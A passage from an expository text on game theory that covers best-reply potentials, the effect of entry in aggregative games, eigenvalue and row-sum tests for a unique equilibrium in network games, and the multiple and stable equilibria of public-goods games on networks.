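Novshek's argument is intricate, and Kukushkin (2005), in *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions*, doubted that the original text amounts to a proof. He had published a rigorous version in 1994, which also covers players who choose from separate values such as whole numbers. The 2005 paper instead constructs one function of all the actions that increases whenever a player switches to a best response, even though no player is trying to maximise it.

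For a game with substitutes and a common sum, let b_i(y) be player i's best response when the others' total is y. The function is

P = A_1(x_1) + ... + A_N(x_N) − (the sum of x_i x_j over all pairs),

where A_i(x_i) is the area under the curve b_i, cut off at height x_i. Only two parts of P change when player i alone moves, namely A_i(x_i) and the product of x_i with the others' total y. If x_i goes up slightly, the area gains a thin strip whose length is the range of totals at which player i would want more than x_i. The product grows by y times the same small amount. The strip is longer than y if player i wants more than x_i at the current total, and shorter if it wants less. So P goes up as x_i moves towards the best response, and the argument never uses the shape of the payoff.

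If we consider only actions that are a best response to something the other players might do, the actions that maximise P form an equilibrium, because if any player were not at a best response, switching to one would raise P. In the set-up cost example, this restriction leaves out outputs between 0 and 2. With four firms and a set-up cost of 4, P is 19 when two firms produce 3 each, and 18.375 when three firms produce 2.25 each. Both are equilibria, but only the first maximises P.

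Kukushkin's version lets each pair of players have its own weight, as long as the weight is the same in both directions. His example is a group of car park owners who choose how much lighting to install. Light from one car park spills into the others, more so if they are close, and reduces insurance costs there. Equal weights make sense here because the distance between two car parks is the same in both directions, but they would not make sense for the corner shop and the supermarket.

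Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk adapted the technique to games from Huang's 2002 work on another problem. Jensen extended it to the quasi-aggregative games of the previous section. The function P is a best-reply potential, meaning that a player that maximises it over its own action is making a best response. Jensen's approach needs a function g of all the actions that, for every player i, splits into a part that depends on x_i and the aggregate that player i faces, and a part outside player i's control. The sum of products is the simplest case, since for player i it is x_i y plus terms that do not contain x_i. Jensen also requires that best responses fall as the aggregate rises.

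Kukushkin (2015), in *Cournot tâtonnement in aggregative games with monotone best responses*, removed a continuity condition from Jensen's result and showed by example that the aggregate has to be a single number. In the example, three players each choose whether to act, and the aggregate records separately who acts. Player 1 acts exactly when player 2 does not, player 2 exactly when player 3 does not, and player 3 exactly when player 1 does not. More activity by others never makes anyone more willing to act, yet there is no equilibrium. If player 1 acts, player 3 does not, so player 2 does, and then player 1 should not. If player 1 does not act, player 3 does, so player 2 does not, and then player 1 should.

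When actions are complements, existence is easier to prove. Tarski's fixed point theorem for increasing functions gives an equilibrium even if best responses jump upwards, provided the actions are bounded.

### What a new player does

Share functions also show what happens when a player joins. The newcomer's share is zero or positive at every X, so the sum of shares rises or stays the same. Because that sum falls as X grows, it reaches 1 at a total that is at least as large as before. Suppose that a fourth firm with a unit cost of 3 enters the three-firm market. Its replacement function is 7 − X, so the new total solves 24 − 3X = X and rises from 5.67 to 6. Firm 1's output falls from 3.33 to 3 and its profit from 11.1 to 9. Firm 2's output falls from 2.33 to 2 and its profit from 5.4 to 4. The newcomer produces 1 unit, and firm 3 stays out. An entrant with a unit cost of 5 would have a dropout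 value of 5, which is below the current total, so it would produce nothing and the equilibrium would stay the same.

Cornes and Hartley extend Corchón's entry result from strong concavity to regular players. An active newcomer still raises the total, and inactive players stay inactive. When a player's payoff falls as the others do more, entry makes every active incumbent worse off. Each incumbent's share falls while the total rises, so the others' total rises too, and the incumbent's best action gives it a lower payoff.

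Under strong concavity, entry lowers every incumbent's action, but without it some incumbents' actions can rise. If a third contestant with c_3 = 3 joins the contest above, total effort rises from 25 to 28.6. Player 2 cuts its effort from 6.25 to 4.1, while player 1 increases its effort from 18.75 to 20.4, and both players' payoffs fall. With complements, entry raises every active incumbent's action, and the incumbents also gain if payoffs rise with the others' actions. For example, when a sixth office joins the five that share a format, each office's use rises from 60 to 80 documents.

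That last figure applies when offices respond to the sum. If they respond to the average with K fixed at −1/2, everyone stays at 60. The theorem does not cover that case, because the newcomer has changed the incumbents' payoff functions.

As more low-cost firms enter, the high-cost firms stop producing. If the price is 10 − X and n firms each have a unit cost of 1, their total output X is 9n/(n + 1), which reaches 8 when n is 8. At that point firm 2, whose unit cost is 2, produces nothing. As n grows, the total approaches 9, the dropout value of the cheapest firms.

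## Testing for a single equilibrium on a network

Solving for the total works because all players respond to the same total. Suppose instead that four players stand in a ring and each responds to the average of its two neighbours' actions. Player 1's best response then depends on players 2 and 4, and player 2's on players 1 and 3. Knowing that all four actions sum to 40 does not determine what player 1 will do, because its neighbours may contribute anything from 0 to 40 of that sum. We therefore have to solve one equation per player.

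We can still solve those equations by trial. If we guess which players are active, the equations for those players are linear, and we can easily check whether the solution is an equilibrium. *Strategic Interaction and Networks* (Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours, 2014) describes this method, which tries every possible set of active players. There are 16 sets for four players but more than a million for 20. Calculating one number from the network and comparing it with the reaction strength K takes much less computation. If the number is small enough, there is exactly one equilibrium.

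### Stacking the marginal costs

Parise and Ozdaglar work with costs, which are payoffs with the sign reversed. In the reference example on a network, player i's marginal cost is

F_i(x) = x_i + K z_i − a.

If F_i is positive, the player would save by doing a little less, and if it is negative, by doing a little more. Let F(x) be the list of all N marginal costs. A set of actions x* is a Nash equilibrium exactly when, for every feasible set of actions x,

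F_1(x*)(x_1 − x_1*) + ... + F_N(x*)(x_N − x_N*) ≥ 0.

This condition is a variational inequality. Each term is the first-order change in player i's own cost when it moves from x_i* to x_i. Since the inequality must hold even when x differs from x* in only one player's action, no term can be negative, so no small move lowers any player's own cost to first order. If each player's cost is convex in its own action, large moves do not lower it either. The firms with set-up costs in the previous section do not have convex costs.

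The shop on the square and its four competitors on side streets each respond to the sum of their competitors' choices, with a = 30 and K = 1/2. In equilibrium, the shop on the square chooses 0 and the others choose 30. Marginal cost is 0 + 60 − 30 = 30 for the shop on the square and 30 + 0 − 30 = 0 for each of the others. The left side of the inequality is therefore 30 times whatever the shop on the square might choose, which is never negative.

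If the two players in every pair affect each other equally, so that K_i G_ij = K_j G_ji, there is a single function whose slopes are the marginal costs, and the variational inequality is the first-order condition for minimising it. Bramoullé and colleagues rely on such a function, which is closely related to the one Kukushkin constructed. The variational inequality does not require one, so it also covers unequal effects, such as those between a supermarket and a corner shop that hardly affects it.

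### Two properties that rule out a second equilibrium

F is strongly monotone if there is a number c > 0 such that, for any two sets of actions x and y,

the sum over i of (F_i(x) − F_i(y))(x_i − y_i) ≥ c times the sum over i of (x_i − y_i)².

However the players' actions change, their marginal costs must on balance move in the same direction. Now suppose that x and y are both equilibria. The variational inequality at x, applied to y, and the one at y, applied to x, add up to

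the sum over i of (F_i(x) − F_i(y))(x_i − y_i) ≤ 0.

Strong monotonicity makes this sum positive unless x and y are the same, so there cannot be two equilibria.

The condition also guarantees that an equilibrium exists. J. B. Rosen proved a similar theorem in 1965 for games with bounded actions, where the sum only has to be positive. When actions are unbounded, a positive sum does not guarantee an equilibrium. For example, if a lone player's marginal cost is −e^(−x), it always rises with x but never reaches zero, so the player always gains by doing more. The constant c excludes such cases.

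When each player picks a single number, it is enough for F to be a uniform P-function, which is a weaker property. This means there is a constant c > 0 such that, for any x and y, the largest of the products (F_i(x) − F_i(y))(x_i − y_i) is at least c times the sum of the (x_i − y_i)². So whenever actions change, at least one player's marginal cost moves in the same direction as its own action. If x and y are both equilibria, none of these products can be positive, because the variational inequality holds for each player separately. There is therefore at most one equilibrium, and the constant c ensures that one exists.

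A game between two players with different reaction strengths can have a single equilibrium even when F is not monotone. Let a = 30, K_1 = 4 and K_2 = 0.1. If player 1 does one unit more and player 2 one unit less, player 1's marginal cost changes by 1 − 4 = −3 and player 2's by −1 + 0.1 = −0.9. Multiplying each player's change in action by the change in their marginal cost gives −3 and 0.9. The sum is negative, so F is not monotone. A P-function needs only one of these products to be positive for each change in actions, and here player 2's is. With two players, F is a P-function whenever K_1 K_2 is below 1, and here it is 0.4. Strong monotonicity requires the average of K_1 and K_2 to lie between −1 and 1, and here it is 2.05. The game has one equilibrium, in which player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 chooses 30.

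Work on learning often assumes strong monotonicity. In *Learning in Time-Varying Monotone Network Games with Dynamic Populations*, Al Taha, Rokade and Parise (2024) assume it for the expected costs of agents whose links and participation change at random from round to round. To use such results, a modeller needs a way to check the assumption.

### Own curvature against neighbour influence

Parise and Ozdaglar's test is

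κ_1 − κ_2 w(G) > 0.

Here κ_1 is the slowest rate at which any player's marginal cost rises with its own action, and κ_2 is the fastest rate at which any player's marginal cost changes, in either direction, with its neighbour aggregate. The number w(G) measures how strongly the network passes changes on. In the reference example, κ_1 = 1 and κ_2 = |K|, so the test requires |K| w(G) < 1. The paper gives three choices for w(G).

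One test uses the largest row sum of G, r, which is the most total weight that any player puts on its neighbours. Suppose there are two equilibria, and let δ be the largest difference between them in any player's action. Then each player's neighbour aggregate differs by at most rδ, and its best response by at most |K|rδ. Equilibrium actions are best responses, so δ is at most |K|rδ. If |K|r is below 1, δ must be zero and the two equilibria are the same. The same argument shows that repeated best responses converge, which a later section covers.

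Another test uses the spectral norm of G. G turns a list of changes in actions into a list of changes in neighbour aggregates. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which G can multiply a list's length, measured as the square root of the sum of squares. When |K| times this norm is below 1, the players' own curvature outweighs the feedback through the network, and F is strongly monotone. The row-sum test guarantees only that F is a P-function.

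Both tests work for substitutes, complements and mixtures of the two, and for links that run one way. When every link has the same weight in both directions, the spectral norm is never larger than the largest row sum, so the row-sum test can improve on the spectral-norm test only when some weights differ by direction.

If players respond to averages, every row of G sums to 1 and the row-sum test reduces to |K| < 1, so a modeller does not need to know the network. *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (2026) shows similarly that a game with random events has exactly one equilibrium on any network where each player has finitely many neighbours, provided that neighbours' influence is weaker than a player's own concavity. *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025) requires the influence times the largest eigenvalue of G to be less than the concavity times N. No weight in that paper's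 networks exceeds 1, so this condition holds on all of them whenever influence is weaker than concavity. When players respond to sums, the row sums grow with the number of neighbours, so the limit on K shrinks.

The tests also apply when players choose several things at once. In one of Parise and Ozdaglar's examples, people divide their effort between crime and education, possibly under a budget. If the two activities interact with strength β in a person's own cost, κ_1 falls from 1 to 1 − |β|. If neighbours influence a person with strength δ within each activity and μ across activities, κ_2 is |δ| + |μ|. With β = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and μ = −0.1, the test requires w(G) to be below 0.5/0.3, about 1.67.

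### The smallest eigenvalue

The row-sum and spectral-norm tests use the size of K but not its sign, which makes them much too strict for substitutes. Suppose four players each respond to the average of the other three, with a = 30 and K = 2. The largest row sum and the spectral norm are both 1, and 1 − 2 × 1 is negative, so the game fails both tests. But every replacement function slopes downwards, so the game has only one equilibrium, in which all four players choose 10.

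An eigenvalue of G is a number λ for which some pattern of changes d makes every player's neighbour aggregate change by exactly λ times that player's own change. When the players' actions change in this pattern, player i's marginal cost changes by

d_i + Kλd_i = (1 + Kλ)d_i.

If all weights are the same in both directions, any set of changes is a combination of such patterns at right angles to one another. F is then strongly monotone exactly when 1 + Kλ is positive for every eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is always negative unless there are no links. For substitutes it is the one that matters, and the condition becomes

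1 − K|λ_min(G)| > 0.

Suppose four players all affect one another, and two raise their actions by 1 while the other two cut theirs by 1. For a player who raises its action, one of the others also raises and two cut, so the average of the others' actions changes by −1/3. This is the smallest eigenvalue, and since 1 − 2/3 is positive, the equilibrium is unique by this test.

If players 1 and 3 on the ring raise their actions by 1 and players 2 and 4 cut theirs by 1, player 1's aggregate falls by 1 because both its neighbours have cut. The smallest eigenvalue is −1, and 1 − 2 is negative, so the test fails. The marginal cost of players 1 and 3 falls instead of rising, which encourages them to raise their actions further.

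The limits for some other networks follow in the same way. In each row of the table, all players have the same number of neighbours and respond to the average of their neighbours.

| Network | Spectral norm | Size of smallest eigenvalue | Test passes for K between 0 and |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four players, all linked | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Ring of four | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring of five | 1 | 0.81 | 1.24 |
| Two groups of three, every link between the groups | 1 | 1 | 1 |
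| Two triangles joined by three links | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |

The last two networks come from Bramoullé and colleagues. Both have six players and nine links, and they differ only in where the links go. If players divide into two sides with links only between them, one side's actions can rise while the other's fall, with no links within a side to dampen the swing. In the triangles, a player's neighbours are also linked to each other and share the adjustment. Adding the two diagonals to the ring of four links every player to every other and raises the limit on K from 1 to 3. Adding links between players on the same side can therefore make the equilibrium unique.

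With all four players linked, the limit of 3 equals N − 1, the boundary found in the previous section. In the Cournot market, K is (N − 1)/2 and the smallest eigenvalue is −1/(N − 1), so K|λ_min(G)| is 1/2 and the market passes the eigenvalue test for any number of firms. It fails the row-sum test with three or more firms.

On a two-sided network, the smallest eigenvalue has the same absolute value as the largest, so the eigenvalue test is no better than the spectral-norm test. The reason is that relabelling the actions on one side of the network turns substitutes into complements. On the ring of four, no player ever wants to choose more than 30, so we can measure the actions of players 2 and 4 by how far they fall below 30 and leave those of players 1 and 3 unchanged. Player 1 then does more when player 2 holds back more, and player 2 holds back more when player 1 does more. *When are complements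 and substitutes dual?* (2026) proves that relabelling can turn substitutes into complements in this way only on two-sided networks.

### Where the eigenvalue conditions came from

For complements, K is negative and the largest eigenvalue is the critical one. In *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted* (Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2006), the players compete with everyone to the same degree but gain from the efforts of those they have links with. In the notation used here, player i's marginal cost is

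F_i = βx_i + γX − λz_i − α,

where X is the total of all actions, γ is the strength of the general competition and λ is the strength of the local complementarity. The theorem guarantees one equilibrium, with every player active, if β is greater than λ times the largest eigenvalue of G. The condition does not mention γ. When actions change by d, the general competition adds γ(d_1 + ... + d_N)² to the sum in the definition of strong monotonicity, and a square is never negative. Competition that affects everyone equally therefore never endangers uniqueness.

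With complements alone, the condition is almost exact. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, writes the equilibrium as a series in which each player starts from what it would do alone, then adds its response to its neighbours, its response to their responses, and so on. For the offices that share a file format, with a = 30 and K = −1/2, the series 30 + 15 + 7.5 + ... adds up to 60. The result is the same on any network in which offices respond to averages. If the feedback is too strong, the terms grow, and there is no finite equilibrium unless something caps the actions.

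In 2014, Bramoullé and colleagues proved that the condition on the smallest eigenvalue guarantees a single equilibrium in games of substitutes. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (2026) still cites this condition as the test for uniqueness in that class. The proof assumes linear best responses and uses a potential function, which all players act as if they were maximising and which has a single peak when the condition holds. Parise and Ozdaglar extend the result to nonlinear best responses.

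The extension needs two side conditions, one of which is that actions are substitutes. If K = −1, a = 0, and each of N > 2 players responds to the average of all the others, then each player's best response is to copy that average, so any common action is an equilibrium. The eigenvalue test still passes, because the smallest eigenvalue is −1/(N − 1).

The other side condition concerns players with different reaction strengths. Suppose ten players respond to the sum of the others, nine of them with K_i = 0.1 and the tenth with 0.9. The smallest eigenvalue is −1 and the test uses the largest K_i, so it passes with 0.1 to spare, but F is not monotone. If the nine each do one unit more and the tenth does three units less, the products of each player's change in action and change in F add up to 13.5 for the nine and −15.3 for the tenth, so their sum is negative. Dividing each player's cost by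 its own K_i leaves every best response unchanged and makes the game strongly monotone. The original F is therefore a P-function, and there is one equilibrium. This argument works only when each player chooses a single number. Whether the test also works for players who choose several numbers and differ in how they react is an open problem.

The test requires the weight between two players to be the same in both directions. This fails when players respond to the average of their neighbours and have different numbers of neighbours. Bramoullé and colleagues show that a change of units fixes this by replacing both G_ij and G_ji with the square root of their product. The test then uses the smallest eigenvalue of the new matrix. In the star of five shops that respond to averages, the weights 1/4 and 1 both become 1/2, the smallest eigenvalue is −1, and the test requires K < 1. For substitutes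 on other networks with one-way or unequal links, they suggest averaging G_ij and G_ji instead, which gives a valid but often stricter test.

### When influence runs one way

Parise and Ozdaglar illustrate the row-sum test with a small network in which actions are complements and one agent, a trend-setter, influences the others much more than anyone else does. The largest row sum is 1.2 and the spectral norm is 1.7437. The row-sum test shows that the equilibrium is unique for reaction strengths up to 1/1.2, or 0.8333, while the spectral-norm test shows this only up to 0.5735. Each row sum measures the influence that one agent receives, and no agent receives much. The spectral norm is larger because it also reflects how much the trend-setter influences the others.

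The gap between the two tests grows with the number of followers. If 100 players each respond to one leader with a weight of 1, and the leader responds to nobody, the largest row sum is 1 but the spectral norm is 10. The row-sum test then allows reaction strengths up to 1, and the spectral-norm test only up to 0.1. If instead one player responds to the sum of 100 others who respond to nobody, the spectral norm is again 10 but the largest row sum is 100, so the spectral-norm test allows stronger reactions.

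Both tests can be improved on for these networks. The leader with 100 followers chooses a whatever the followers do, and each follower has one best response to a, so the equilibrium is unique for any K. Ballester and colleagues remark that their theorem also holds for one-way links if the largest eigenvalue is replaced by the spectral radius, which is the size of the eigenvalue furthest from zero. The spectral radius is never larger than the spectral norm or the largest row sum, and it is 0 in both networks with 100 followers or neighbours. For the trend-setter network, the equilibrium is therefore unique up to at least 0.8333. But the row-sum and spectral-norm tests have the advantage of covering curved best responses and players who choose several things at once.

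### What the tests miss

The equilibrium can be unique even when a test fails, as in the star of five shops when each responds to the sum of its competitors' actions. The theorem of Ballester and colleagues treats all the shops as competing with one another, and the missing links as complements that cancel this competition. It guarantees one equilibrium for K below 1/4, the point at which the shop on the square stops selling. The smallest eigenvalue is −2, so the eigenvalue test extends this to K below 1/2. Bramoullé and colleagues solve the star directly and find that the equilibrium is unique for every K below 1.

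The tests can be even stricter when best responses are curved, because κ_2 is the steepest reaction anywhere on the curve. Parise and Ozdaglar describe a race between two players who choose efforts from 1 to 5. The best response to a rival's effort z is 1 + γz(5 − z), capped at 5, so a player works harder as the rival does until z reaches 2.5, and less after that. The reaction is steepest at z = 5, where its slope has size 5γ, so the tests guarantee a single equilibrium only for γ below 0.2. The equilibrium is in fact unique for γ up to about 0.487, because the players' efforts stay well below 5. For games with complements, Belhaj and colleagues proved in 2014 that if best responses rise but flatten out, the equilibrium can be unique however strong the network effects are.

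The tests also depend on marginal costs, so they do not apply directly to players who choose from a short list of options. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (2026) studies networks of conformists, who want to match their neighbours, and rebels, who want to differ from them. It shows when an equilibrium exists on some kinds of network, but leaves uniqueness open and suggests starting with the smallest eigenvalue.

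For substitutes with straight-line best responses, Bramoullé and colleagues prove that if all players are alike and have the same number of neighbours, the equilibrium is unique if and only if the eigenvalue test passes. When players on such a network respond to averages, everyone choosing a/(1 + K) is always an equilibrium. If K|λ_min(G)| is above 1, the function that the players act as if they were maximising has no peak at which everyone is active, so its highest point is another equilibrium, in which somebody does nothing. The ring of four with K = 2 therefore has at least one equilibrium besides the one in which everyone chooses 10.

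## When there are several equilibria

When a game fails the tests for a single equilibrium, a modeller has to list its equilibria and work out which ones the players can reach. The ring of four with K = 2 is small enough to do this by hand. Let a = 1, so that each action is a fraction of what a player would do alone. Each player responds to the average of two neighbours, so the best response is

x_i = max(0, 1 − the sum of the two neighbours' actions).

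We can therefore test every set of active players for an equilibrium, as in the previous section. The active players' equations must have a positive solution, and the actions of each inactive player's neighbours must add up to at least 1.

| Active players | Number of such sets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Fails, because everyone would want to do 1 |
| One player | 4 | Fails, because the player opposite has two idle neighbours and would start |
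| Two neighbours | 4 | Fails, because they do 1 between them, so each idle player sees less than 1 and would start |
| Two opposite players | 2 | Equilibrium, with 1 each |
| Three players | 4 | Fails, because the equations give two of the three an action of 0 |
| All four | 1 | Equilibrium, with 1/3 each |

The game therefore has exactly three equilibria: (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). All four players have the same payoff function and the same position on the ring, but in the first two equilibria they don't all choose the same action.

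Three players who all respond to each other have more equilibria when K = 3. Each one's best response is max(0, 1 − 1.5 times the sum of the other two). If all three are active, each does 1/4. If two are active, each does 0.4, and the third stays out because 1 − 1.5 × 0.8 is negative. If one is active, it does 1 and keeps the other two out. Each nonempty set of players is the active set in one equilibrium, so there are seven. The same happens with N players who all respond to each other whenever K is above N − 1, so ten such players have 1,023 equilibria.

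### Doing everything or nothing

In (1, 0, 1, 0), each player does either what it would do alone or nothing. *Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) studies such specialised equilibria in a game where people benefit from their neighbours' efforts. For example, a farmer who can see the results of a neighbour's trial plot has less reason to plant one. Bramoullé and colleagues cite evidence that Indian farmers experimented less with new crops during the green revolution when their neighbours experimented more.

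In this game, player i receives b(x_i + the sum of its neighbours' efforts) − c x_i. The benefit b rises more and more slowly as total effort grows, and its slope falls to the cost c when the total reaches 1. Each player therefore tops up its neighbours' efforts to 1, or does nothing if they already reach 1. On the ring of four, this best response is the same as before, so the equilibria are also the same, but the payoffs differ. With the reference payoff, the idle players in (1, 0, 1, 0) receive 0 and the active ones 1/2. In the farmers' game, the idle players are better off than the active ones, because they learn from two trial plots at no cost to themselves.

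Specialised equilibria correspond to maximal independent sets. An independent set is a group of players with no links among them, and it is maximal if everyone outside the group has a link to at least one member. Suppose the members each do 1 and everyone else does 0. The members want to do 1 because their neighbours are idle, and the others want to do 0 because their neighbours already do at least 1 in total. Conversely, in a specialised equilibrium two active players cannot be neighbours, because each would prefer to stop, and an idle player must have an active neighbour.

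Every network has a maximal independent set. One can build it by going through the players in turn and adding each one who has no link to a player already chosen. Every network therefore has a specialised equilibrium. Bramoullé and Kranton found that many networks have no other kind of equilibrium.

The star of five is one of them. If the centre did something between 0 and 1, each outer player would make up the rest, and the centre would then want to do less. This leaves two equilibria, one where the centre does 1 and the others nothing, and one where the four outer players do 1 each and the centre nothing. The sum of payoffs is 5b(1) − c in the first and 4b(1) + b(4) − 4c in the second. The second sum is lower because going from 1 to 4 units adds less than 3c to the centre's benefit. Bramoullé and Kranton conclude more generally that specialisation can be good for the group as a whole when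 the contributors have links to many others.

All this assumes that a neighbour's effort is a perfect substitute for one's own. If each unit of a neighbour's effort replaces only a fraction δ of a unit, an idle player needs at least 1/δ active neighbours. On the ring of four, an idle player has two, so the specialised equilibria exist for any K of 1 or more. On a ring of five with K = 1.5, where δ is 0.75, some idle player would always have only one active neighbour, so there is no specialised equilibrium. In one of the other equilibria, one player exerts effort 1, its two neighbours exert none, and the remaining two, who are adjacent, exert 0.57 each.

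Allouch and King (2019), in *Constrained public goods in networks*, extend the model to players with a limit on what they can contribute, and characterise the equilibria in which nobody contributes an intermediate amount. When links run one way, the specialised equilibria correspond to the network's kernels, according to *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (2025). A kernel is a set of players who do not affect one another, and every player outside the set is affected by at least one of them. If influence never runs in a circle, there is exactly one specialised equilibrium. If player 1 responds only to player 2, player 2 only to player 3 and player 3 only to player 1, there is no specialised equilibrium, and in the only equilibrium each player contributes 1/2.

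### Infinitely many equilibria

Adding a fifth player to the ring, with K still at 2, gives infinitely many equilibria. For example, player 1 does 1, players 2 and 5 do nothing, and players 3 and 4 do any two amounts that add up to 1. Neither player 3 nor player 4 wants to change, because their total is exactly 1, and players 2 and 5 each have neighbours who do at least 1 in total. Shifting effort from player 3 to player 4 moves the group from one specialised equilibrium to another, where a different pair can share effort in the same way. These equilibria form a closed loop with the five specialised ones at its corners. The only other equilibrium is 1/3 for everyone.

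Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, show that such a continuum exists whenever two maximal independent sets have the same size and differ in one member. They checked every connected network of four to ten players. The condition holds for four of the six networks with four players and for 99.5 per cent of the 11.7 million with ten. But this is specific to perfect substitutes. Bramoullé and colleagues prove that, for any given network, the number of equilibria is finite for all but finitely many values of δ.

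### Everyone high or everyone low

With complements, several equilibria can arise because each player does more when the others do more. Suppose actions run from 0 to 1 and the best response is −0.5 + 2m, cut off at 0 and 1, where m is the other players' average action. This is the game of the two offices that dislike a file format unless the other uses it, with the cap of 30 documents rescaled to 1. It has three equilibria, in which all players choose 0, all choose 0.5 or all choose 1.

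There are no other equilibria, because players who all respond to each other cannot end up doing different amounts. If one did more than another, the one doing less would face the higher average and would want to do at least as much. This argument fails on a network. For example, two groups of four can stay at different levels if each player is linked to the three others in their group and to one player in the other group. If one group does 1 and the other 0, the active players see an average of 3/4, just enough to keep them at 1, and the idle players see 1/4, just low enough to keep them at 0.

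Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, study people who choose between two options, with some randomness in each choice. Call the options +1 and −1, and let m be the average choice in a large group. Choosing +1 pays h + Jm and choosing −1 pays the opposite, where h is a preference that everyone shares and J is the strength of social influence. Random differences in taste, whose size is T, make people sometimes choose the option that pays less. With the usual assumption about these differences, the average choice is tanh((h + Jm)/T), an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 as m grows. An equilibrium is an average that reproduces itself:

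m = tanh((h + Jm)/T).

Such a point is an example of a quantal response equilibrium, which a later section covers.

If h = 0, an even split (m = 0) is always an equilibrium, and the curve has slope J/T there. If J/T is at most 1, the curve crosses the line of equal values only at that point. If J/T is above 1, the curve is steeper than the line at m = 0 and bends back across it on both sides, so there are three equilibria. The shares choosing +1 in these equilibria are about 25, 50 and 75 per cent at J/T = 1.1, and about 7, 50 and 93 per cent at J/T = 1.5.

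A shared preference can remove the equilibria that go against it. At J/T = 1.5, there are three equilibria only while |h| is below about 0.21T. Above that, only the equilibrium with a majority for the preferred option remains. When there are three equilibria, two groups with identical preferences can behave very differently, and Brock and Durlauf offer this as an explanation for large differences in choices between groups.

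### A race that splits the players

The two-player race described by Parise and Ozdaglar mixes substitutes and complements. Each player's best response is 1 + γz(5 − z), capped at 5. There is always an equilibrium in which both players make the same effort. It is the only equilibrium for γ below 0.4866, and above that value there are three in total.

The change comes when each player's reaction at the equal-effort equilibrium reaches −1, so that one more unit of effort from one player makes the other do one unit less. The reaction to an effort of x is γ(5 − 2x). Setting this to −1 and combining it with x = 1 + γx(5 − x) gives 3x² − 12x + 5 = 0. The relevant solution is x ≈ 3.53, where γ ≈ 0.4866.

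At γ = 0.6, both agents can make an effort of 3.77 in equilibrium, or one can make 4.62 and the other 2.04. As γ grows, the unequal efforts move further apart, and from γ = 1 onwards they are 5 and 1.

### Which equilibria survive a small push

An equilibrium is locally stable if players who start close to it return to it. To test this, suppose every player moves gradually towards its current best response. On the ring of four, the equal split is unstable. As the previous section showed, if players 1 and 3 do slightly more and players 2 and 4 slightly less, players 1 and 3 have reason to do still more and players 2 and 4 to do still less.

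The equilibrium (1, 0, 1, 0) is stable. Each idle player's neighbours do a total of 2, and the idle players would start only if that total fell below 1. The active players are not neighbours, so a small change in one does not affect the other. The players' starting point determines which of the two specialised equilibria they reach. If players 1 and 3 together start by doing more than players 2 and 4, then players 1 and 3 end up doing all the work. If the two totals are exactly equal, the players move to the unstable equal split.

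Of the seven equilibria among three players with K = 3, only the three with one active player pass the same test. With two or more active, a player's best response to one extra unit from another is to do 1.5 units less, so any difference between them grows. In the race, the equal-effort equilibrium becomes unstable at the value of γ where the unequal ones appear. For games of substitutes, Bramoullé and colleagues show that if no idle player is on the verge of starting, an isolated equilibrium is stable when the network among its active players passes the eigenvalue test. Idle players can therefore make an equilibrium stable by separating the active ones in the network.

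A stable equilibrium need not be the best one. On the star of five with perfect substitutes, the sum of payoffs is higher when the centre does the work, but that equilibrium is unstable. If the centre cuts its effort by 0.01, each outer player wants to contribute 0.01. The outer players' total effort is then 0.04, so the centre wants to cut its own effort by 0.04 instead of 0.01, and the process continues until the outer players do everything. When each outer player contributes 1, their total effort is 4 and the centre has no reason to start contributing.

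When equilibria form a continuum, no single one can be stable, because a small push can move the players to a neighbouring equilibrium, where they stay. For this reason, the earlier work on public goods found no stable outcome in many networks. Bervoets and Faure ask instead whether a whole connected set of equilibria attracts the players, and prove that every network has at least one such set. To test a set, they look only at the specialised equilibria it contains. The set attracts the players if, in each of these equilibria and for every active player, the idle players who depend on that player alone are all linked to one another.

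On the ring of five, each active player has one such dependant, so the ring passes the test and the loop attracts. On the star, the equilibrium with an active centre fails the test because the centre's four dependants are not linked to each other. Of the six connected networks with four players, only the ring of four has two separate attracting sets. With ten players, 32 per cent of networks have more than one attracting set, and on those networks the starting point can decide the outcome.

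A modeller who wants to select one equilibrium may pick the one that maximises the potential function, which the players act as if they were maximising. With perfect substitutes, the function's value at a specialised equilibrium is half the number of active players, so it is highest when the active players form the largest possible independent set. Finding that set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large networks. On the star, this rule selects the equilibrium in which four players are active, although one would be enough.

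### Largest and smallest equilibria

Games of complements are easier to analyse because their equilibria have an order. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) summarises the theory for games with bounded actions. These games have a largest equilibrium, in which every player does at least as much as in any other, and a smallest one. If everyone starts at the maximum and repeatedly plays a best response, actions fall step by step to the largest equilibrium. If everyone starts at zero, actions rise to the smallest. If the two equilibria are the same, the players reach that equilibrium from any starting point.

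With the best response −0.5 + 2m, the smallest equilibrium is 0, the middle one is 0.5 and the largest is 1. The players' distance from 0.5 doubles in each round until they reach 0 or 1, so players who all start at 0.6 go to 0.7, 0.9 and 1, while players who all start at 0.4 go to 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The middle equilibrium separates the starting points that lead to 1 from those that lead to 0.

When each player gains from higher actions by the others, every player is best off in the largest equilibrium and worst off in the smallest. With the reference payoff, each player receives 1 when all choose 1, 0.125 when all choose 0.5, and 0 when all choose 0.

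A temporary change can therefore have a permanent effect. Suppose that a subsidy raises a from −0.5 to 0.1. Zero is then no longer an equilibrium, and players who start there move to 0.1, then 0.3, 0.7 and 1. When the subsidy ends, they stay at 1. A smaller subsidy that raises a only to −0.3 does not move players who start at 0. It lowers the middle equilibrium from 0.5 to 0.3, even though each player wants to do more than before at any given average. Vives and Vravosinos cite a general result by Echenique that an equilibrium that moves backward in this way is unstable.

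Equilibria with substitutes usually have no such order. On the ring of four, for example, some players' actions are higher in (1, 0, 1, 0) than in (0, 1, 0, 1), and others' are lower. On a two-sided network, reversing the order of one side's actions gives the equilibria an order. On the ring, these two equilibria then become the largest and the smallest, with the equal split between them.

### Contagion from a small group

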